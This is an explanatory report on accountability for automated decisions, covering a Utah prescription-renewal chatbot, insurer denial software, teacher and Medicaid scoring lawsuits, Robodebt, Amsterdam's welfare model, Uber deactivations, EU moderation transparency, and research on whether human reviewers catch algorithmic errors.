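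In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the chatbot would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. If the chatbot performed equally well on its own, reviewing a 10 percent sample of its renewals would catch only six or seven of those 65.

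Those 65 disagreements are not necessarily dangerous errors. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

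In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic chatbot pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply once the chatbot acts without physician review, which the American College of Physicians opposes.

The critics also wanted the chatbot to see a patient's full health record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replied that this would hold the chatbot to a standard that several ordinary channels don't meet, since pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing history alone. This repeats the complaint about double standards, but the memorandum partly answers it by conceding that a pharmacist usually speaks to the patient face to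 face, and that missing records matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

Doctronic's position on liability was the opposite of the retinopathy company's. Its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

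IDx-DR also had to pass a trial before clinics could use it, while Utah is collecting its evidence from patients who already use the chatbot. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, but Doctronic regards its chatbot as practising medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA may move closer to Utah's approach. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper from August in which the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

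### Refusing to pay for care

Health insurers also use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether they will pay for it. An insurer saves money when it refuses, so a patient who is denied has more reason for suspicion than one whose photograph a clinic's software misreads.

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out the claims because the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Cigna described the program as a simple sorting tool that sped up payments.

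Later that year, families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They said the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed.

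The families put the program's error rate at 90 percent because that share of appealed denials was reversed. But they also said that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor guide to denials that were not appealed.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that judgement. Software that insurers use in the process must take account of the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about groups. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so a program can probably still approve a routine request.

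The law treats wrong denials differently from wrong approvals, and a program may not issue a denial by itself, however accurate it is. California insurers already had to give patients the clinical reasons for a denial, so the law mainly adds a requirement that a person make the decision.

Other states word their laws differently. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", while Nebraska only prevents AI from being the sole basis for one. These laws also have limited reach. UnitedHealth's patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which federal rules govern, so SB 1120 would not have helped them. And Cigna's doctors had formally made all of those denials, so requiring a doctor to make the decision achieves little if the doctor doesn't read the file.

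### Why uptake is slow

The retinopathy test helps test whether demands for explanation hold medical AI back, because no doctor has to review its reasoning. The FDA authorised it in 2018. Yet a search of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 by Kevin Wu and colleagues found only 15,097 for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Some clinics may have used the test without billing for it in a traceable way, but use was clearly low.

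Payment is one likely reason, because the test had no billing code of its own until 2021. Another is the difficulty of fitting the test into a clinic's work. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a similar Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand, where it rejected 21 percent of the images as too poor to grade, often because of bad lighting. Nurses had to retake pictures or refer patients who might have been healthy. In the IDx-DR trial, the program could grade 96 percent of patients, but staff could retake pictures several times and use eye drops to widen the pupils.

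Doctors also have to consider their own liability. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued that American malpractice law protects doctors who follow standard care, which gives them a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. Explaining the AI's output doesn't remove that incentive. A developer might reduce it by accepting liability, but only for the mistakes it agrees to cover.

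Poor performance at new sites may be the most serious obstacle, and using a model that people can read doesn't remove it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The program used a form of logistic regression, which is far simpler than most models that read medical images. Hospitals had to test it on their own patients to discover the problem.

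No study has separated these causes, and explanation requirements may matter more for software that works from patient records than for image readers. A developer of records software can avoid FDA review by building a program that a doctor can check, which is an incentive to prefer a simpler design. It is hard to know how many opaque but more accurate programs developers have abandoned to avoid review, because products that never reach the FDA leave no public record.

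## What happened when governments and platforms automated decisions?

Banks and medical developers often have to answer questions about a model before they use it, but public bodies and online platforms have more often automated decisions first and faced questions later from people who had already lost a job, a benefit or an account.

### Scores that teachers could not check

Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which the software company SAS calculated from pupils' standardised test results. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference might vary by chance. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. Teachers scoring −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different ratings,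 although an expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, between 20 and 25 percent of those rated ineffective left. The district denied that it dismissed anyone on the score alone, but it had sent four teachers letters saying that its board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for poor pupil progress or low scores.

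The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied the constitutional rule that a state may not take a person's property, which can include a job, without due process. Under that rule, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any mistake in it. Houston's teachers could not show mistakes in their scores because SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and would not share them even with the district, which never checked the scores. An expert working for the teachers had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores.

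The district also would not promptly correct a single wrong score. It told teachers that a correction required paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. To verify her own score, a teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the others.

The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested again, and an appeals court ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a retest. The Houston judge took the same view of the district's general descriptions of EVAAS. The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge replied that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without exposing the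 secrets.

The teachers also argued that the scores were so unstable, and so biased against some kinds of classes, that they bore no rational relation to good teaching. They lost that argument because the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that may produce only marginal results. The surviving claim was therefore about whether teachers could check that SAS had followed its own method, not whether the method was good. A vendor could pass that test with a very complex model by letting a teacher's expert rerun it on the original data, but would fail it by keeping even a one-line formula secret.

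The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, though it was still considering similar products. Ravitch (2017) quotes one reaction that dismissals based on these scores were over in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. If so, the demand for an explanation stopped the system, but mainly because of commercial secrecy.

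### A disability budget that nobody could trace

Idaho sets a yearly spending limit for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The money comes from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor visits the person and ticks boxes about how much help they need with tasks such as eating and dressing, and software converts the answers into dollars. It starts from a fixed amount and adds or subtracts a sum for each answer:

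budget = fixed amount + adjustment₁ + adjustment₂ + …

For one participant in 2011, the fixed amount was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers. The model is interpretable because anyone with the table of adjustments could check the sum.

The participants didn't have the table. In 2011 the state cut budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. A federal judge, Lynn Winmill, froze the cuts and told the state to write a proper notice. In 2014 he rejected the state's second attempt because it listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying which ones had affected each person's, according to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). He also extended the freeze to everyone in the programme. That order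 would restore over $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*).

The lawsuit then exposed how the state had built the tool. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that officials had started with 3,512 records and could use only 733 of them. Many of the rest were plainly wrong, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. State employees estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of the roughly 3,600 participants too little, but they had never checked. They had planned to test the tool regularly, but a manager testified that lawyers had advised them to stop testing while the case continued, so the lawsuit delayed evidence of the tool's accuracy.

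Before the state abolished staff review of individual budgets, 62 percent of reviewed budgets went up. These budgets, like appealed insurance denials, were probably not typical, but the figure is still alarming. In the appeal process that remained, a manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it. No written rule defined that phrase, and people who were refused did not learn why. They could see the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities, but could not use it at a hearing because the publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian to help them.

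Judge Winmill ruled that both the unreliable tool and the weak appeals violated due process. He applied a test that weighs what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken loss, and the value of extra safeguards against their cost. Under this test, the risk of error affects how much procedure the state owes, and he wrote that a tool with this many errors makes testing and a robust appeal especially important. He ordered the state to plan for regular tests, a written definition of "health and safety", use of the booklet in appeals, and a committed representative for each participant. Even the full table of adjustments would not have revealed the worst problem, that its dollar amounts were based on 733 records.

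Idaho settled in 2016 and promised a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up. The publisher of one possible replacement forbids Medicaid recipients to read its manual. The ACLU of Idaho reported that another judge ruled that withholding the manual from participants throughout the process would also violate due process.

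### A simple rule and nobody to answer for it

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government's welfare agency used a computer program to look for people it had supposedly overpaid. The program did not need machine learning. It averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person could not prove it wrong, the agency demanded money back.

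Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the agency says she owes 13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

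This arithmetic is easy to follow, although the agency's early letters did not make it clear. Officials could explain exactly how each debt was calculated, but they had no justification for it. The rule is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have. It also conflicted with the law, which based payments on the income received in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this conflict in 2014, according to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023.

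People could complain to the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, began to rule that debts based on averages had no legal basis. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few other people learned of his rulings. An appeal by the government would have led to a public decision by a higher body, but the government didn't appeal, and it didn't change the scheme. It gave way only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court. By then it had used Robodebt, which the royal commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

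The rule's simplicity helped critics identify the mistake early in 2017 without seeing any code. But the department could keep the scheme running despite repeatedly losing appeals, because each decision affected only one debt.

### Amsterdam's explainable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures. City employees screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to do the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

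Smart Check's designers chose an explainable boosting machine. Like the boosted credit models, it learns from past cases in many small steps, but it keeps each input's contribution separate, except for a few pairs it may combine. An employee can therefore see how much a person's assets or previous benefits added to the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

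Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on old applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results for two groups.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
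| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harsher on Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often mistaken. No adjustment can equalise all the measures when the groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation. The city chose the second measure so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations.

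Amsterdam then weighted past cases differently in training, depending on the outcome and whether the applicant had a Western nationality. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A council of benefit recipients and advocates still opposed the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

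In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men.

The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it seems. The Pulitzer Center reported that an employee reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare the model only with their earlier work. That work was also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

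Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off would have fixed that, but nobody has found a clear reason for the reversed bias. The explainable design was little help because gender wasn't one of the inputs. An employee could read every contribution to a woman's score and find no sign that the model wrongly flagged women more often. The city discovered the bias by counting mistakes in each group, a method that works equally well for models that can't be explained.

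The project's staff wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured biases in their work.

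An elected council could question the official in charge, and he stopped the system within months. But the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. It lists the model as out of use, but residents who relied on it would not learn that the pilot had failed.

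### Drivers locked out by software

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority decided to fine Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, which cut off their income from Uber. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022.

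Uber's software suspended drivers when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated them too low. Suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). A driver might have taken a detour for an innocent reason, such as a closed road, but the authority found that no person had considered the case before the suspension.

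The authority also found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Uber disputes this, but reports differ on its exact position, which matters for the appeal. Stanciuc reports that Uber denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports only that it no longer does so.

The authority concluded that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and that Article 22 of the GDPR barred it from making them without human involvement. A clearer message to drivers would have fixed only the first problem. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine. The money would not go to the drivers, some of whom lost income eight years ago.

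### Billions of statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms automate content moderation, but a platform that removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. All but the smallest platforms must also send a version without personal data to a public database.

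At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days, and 43 percent of the decisions were fully automated. That is about 21 million statements a day. If an employee spent one minute writing each of them, the platforms would need about 44,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The full database is larger, because older statements remain in downloadable files under the Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024).

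Maynard's independent analysis of the data found that Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings. Most of these decisions therefore have little to do with free speech, and the 43 percent figure is a poor measure of how often software decides what people may post.

The label "fully automated" is also unreliable because platforms apply it to their own decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although both described extensive automated moderation in their published reports. X reported making almost all of its decisions without any automation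 and on the day the content appeared, which the researchers find implausible.

The number of decisions differs between the database and the platforms' reports. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service.

| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
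| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of these gaps may come from labelling. Snapchat attributed almost 1.8 million actions to outside complaints about illegal content in the database, but fewer than 3,000 in its report. Whatever the cause, an outsider can't use the database to establish how much a platform automates.

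The reports must also include the accuracy of the automated systems, which is closer to the evidence a banking supervisor would want. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 percent for user content but a recall of 0.15 percent. Recall normally means the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, which here would be about one in 670. Both figures can be true if nearly all content is harmless, because a system that flags almost nothing is then almost always right. Alternatively, YouTube may have calculated one of the figures in an unusual way.

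### What a standard reason is worth

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call this system "automated transparency". The volume shows that a duty to give reasons can coexist with mass automation. Giving reasons is easier for a platform than for a lender. A lender has to work out which of hundreds of inputs led to a refusal, while moderation software often looks for one kind of violation at a time. If a program that detects nudity removes a photograph, the platform already has its reason and can send the same sentence to millions of people.

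The usefulness of that sentence depends on how much the user already knows. Someone who posted a photograph of a marble statue will understand what went wrong and how to argue against it, but a user whose account is removed for "inauthentic behaviour" won't know which behaviour to defend. Many statements are even vaguer. The most common category in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review found that platforms mostly cite their terms without identifying the provision.

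The Idaho case offers a sensible test for moderation templates. Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho thought a form with tick boxes would be adequate if the assessor also wrote what had changed, for example that the person had become better at dressing. He rejected the state's third draft because an assessor could tick a box to confirm that she had "verified" a change without explaining how. By that standard, a moderation template is adequate if it names the rule and the part of the post that broke it. American due process doesn't bind private platforms in Europe, and a deleted product listing is less serious than a cut in disability care, but in both cases people need to know the specific reason for a decision to challenge it.

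Standard reasons could make a platform's consistency easier to check than individual letters would. A platform that gives the same reason a million times commits itself to following the same rule each time. But the public database contains only descriptions of the decisions, not the posts. A researcher can count removals for nudity, but can't find out whether the platform left similar pictures online.

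Appeals are therefore better evidence about individual decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Both figures show that many stated reasons failed when someone examined them, though neither is an error rate for all decisions.

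That examination requires the original content, and platforms don't always supply it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, reports that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not provide the material it needed to review the decision.

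## Does a human reviewer make an automated decision accountable?

An appeals body can't judge an account suspension without the material behind it, and an employee asked to approve a computer's decision can't judge that decision without the same kind of material. Human sign-off is still the usual way to deploy a system that can't produce reasons for its decisions. A manager or loan officer reviews and confirms the output, so a refused applicant can at least identify a person who made the decision. Under many laws, that person's involvement also exempts the decision from the rules on automated decisions.

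### When a signature counts

In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities said that a token review does not count as human involvement, Rijo reports. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a score without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

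Deployers may have to prove that the review is real. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff in Kraków investigated every signal of possible fraud by drivers. In 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator (the ICO) says that a reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the discretion to alter the outcome. The reviewer must consider every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

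California's test requires the reviewer to understand the output well enough to use it, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently. An earlier draft of the rules also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the rules to uses without human involvement, partly to make them simpler for businesses. The law firm Littler tells employers that they can take a tool out of the rules entirely by meeting all three conditions, but concedes this may be impractical in some situations.

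The second condition is the hardest to meet. A manager who has two hours to review 400 job applications has 18 seconds for each. She may understand the scores and have the authority to ignore them, but she can't analyse an application in that time.

The ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the British employers it looked at described their recruitment tools as decision support, because managers saw the scores and chose whom to take forward. But managers often read the high scorers' answers carefully and barely glanced at the rest. In the ICO's case study, candidates rated "green" get a proper review, while a manager rejects the "red" ones with a click. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the decisions about successful candidates in the same process.

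Employers' accounts are more reassuring. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67 percent reported significant checking. But an employer could sincerely report that it checks outputs even if its managers check only those for candidates they hope to hire.

Data Protection Report (2019), summarising earlier ICO advice, notes that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the decision. It adds that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system is one way to detect those who approve decisions without assessing them, but a careful reviewer of an excellent model would also agree with it nearly every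 time. Airport security managers use a better method. They insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and see whether screeners notice. A lender could do the same with files that contain known mistakes. California's three conditions include no such test.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can reliably oversee algorithms. Green concludes that most research contradicts this assumption, and that the policies also give agencies a reason to adopt faulty tools.

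Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the least experienced readers were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but this fell to 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were correct only 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2025 among doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors given some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for those given sound advice.

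Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where employees use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in 2020 that the employees were less likely to follow a wrong score, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. Having evidence isn't sufficient, since the radiologists also had the scan in front of them, but a reviewer without any has nothing to compare the score with. This supports the Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance that reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

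A reviewer can also spoil correct decisions. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong in a share p of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but also reverses a share w of its correct decisions. She improves the overall result only if

p × c > (1 − p) × w

The more accurate a model is, the fewer correct decisions a reviewer can reverse before she adds as many errors as she removes. If the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and she catches 40 percent of these errors, she corrects 20 decisions, so she must wrongly reverse fewer than 20 of the other 950, or about 2 percent. If the model is wrong in only 10 cases, she corrects 4 at the same rate and must wrongly reverse fewer than 4 of the other 990, or about 0.4 percent.

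*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining people and AI improved results where people were better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI was better.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and drawing on 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of 5.3 points and a loss of 3.5. The loss is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from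 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

An office that gives its officials an AI assistant can expect better decisions than before, but an office whose system already outperforms its officials can expect worse decisions if they have to sign off each one. Both findings are averages over very different tasks, many of which had nothing to do with decisions about people. They can't predict the result in a particular office, so each deployer has reason to test its own reviewers.

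### Do explanations help reviewers say no?

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this in experiments with 3,800 participants, first released in 2018. People estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual flats, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the flats' unusual features.

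*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people working with an AI system chosen to be about as accurate as they were, so that each could in principle correct the other. Participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Working with the AI helped them, but adding explanations didn't help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

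The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But it doesn't show that explanations help people reject wrong advice, which is the reviewer's job. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues had made the same point about earlier studies, which found benefits only when the AI was better than both the person and the team. The new result is also exploratory, since experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

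Explanations can help reviewers catch errors when they make checking easier than doing the task again. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, participants followed fewer wrong answers if the explanation let them verify the route quickly. Similarly, a loan officer could check "three missed payments in March" against the applicant's bank statements, but she would have nothing to check "debt contributed 18 points" against.

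### Who is responsible when nobody could have known?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He started from the common view that people are responsible for something only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. A programmer who writes every rule meets that condition. But when a machine learns its rules from experience and keeps changing, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Blaming either seems unfair, and the machine can't be blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

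In practice, people usually find somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a confused crew. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

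Sign-off puts employees in the same position. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto low-level operators. A manager who has 18 seconds per file is still formally the one who decided each case. If a rejected candidate proves discrimination, the employer can say that the manager had full authority to disagree with the score. Elish's account suggests that responsibility often falls on the wrong person, rather than on nobody, as Matthias feared.

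Making the deployer liable is a practical reply to both. The bank can't predict which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it can estimate how many, and it chose to use the model. The law has long held people liable for things they can't fully predict or control. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were, and employers have to pay for many of their employees' mistakes.

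Courts and regulators have readily held companies responsible for what their software does. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discounted fare, and in 2024 the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. In October 2026 Britain's data regulator said that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

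Liability settles who owes compensation, but not whether anyone deserves moral blame. It also depends on a loss that the law recognises. The Air Canada passenger had a receipt for the fare he overpaid, but a person wrongly refused a loan usually had no right to it, and so may have no claim unless the lender discriminated or broke a specific duty.

### Machines that grant and people who refuse

Another arrangement uses reviewers only for the decisions that most need reasons. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used software to sort applications for visitor visas, starting with those from China and India. The software applies rules that it learned from officers' past decisions and rules that experienced officers wrote. If an application looks routine, the software confirms that the applicant is eligible, and an officer checks only for problems such as a criminal record. Officers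 decide all other applications themselves. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

The Canadian visa system does the reverse of what the ICO found among British employers, whose managers read the strongest applications and left the weakest to the software. An employer wants a few good hires and loses little by rejecting a good candidate without reading the application. Visa applicants rarely ask why they were approved but are owed a justification if they are refused, so the Canadian system assigns officers to the cases where somebody has to write reasons. California follows the same pattern by banning software from denying medical care.

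The department has said that it assesses routine files 87 percent faster this way. Suppose officers spend 15 minutes on the eligibility of each of 1,000 applicants, which takes 250 hours. If the program clears 600, officers can review the remaining 400 at the same pace in 100 hours, which saves public money. If they use the full 250 hours instead, they can spend 37.5 minutes on each of these difficult files and give refused applicants a more careful decision, but the public saves nothing.

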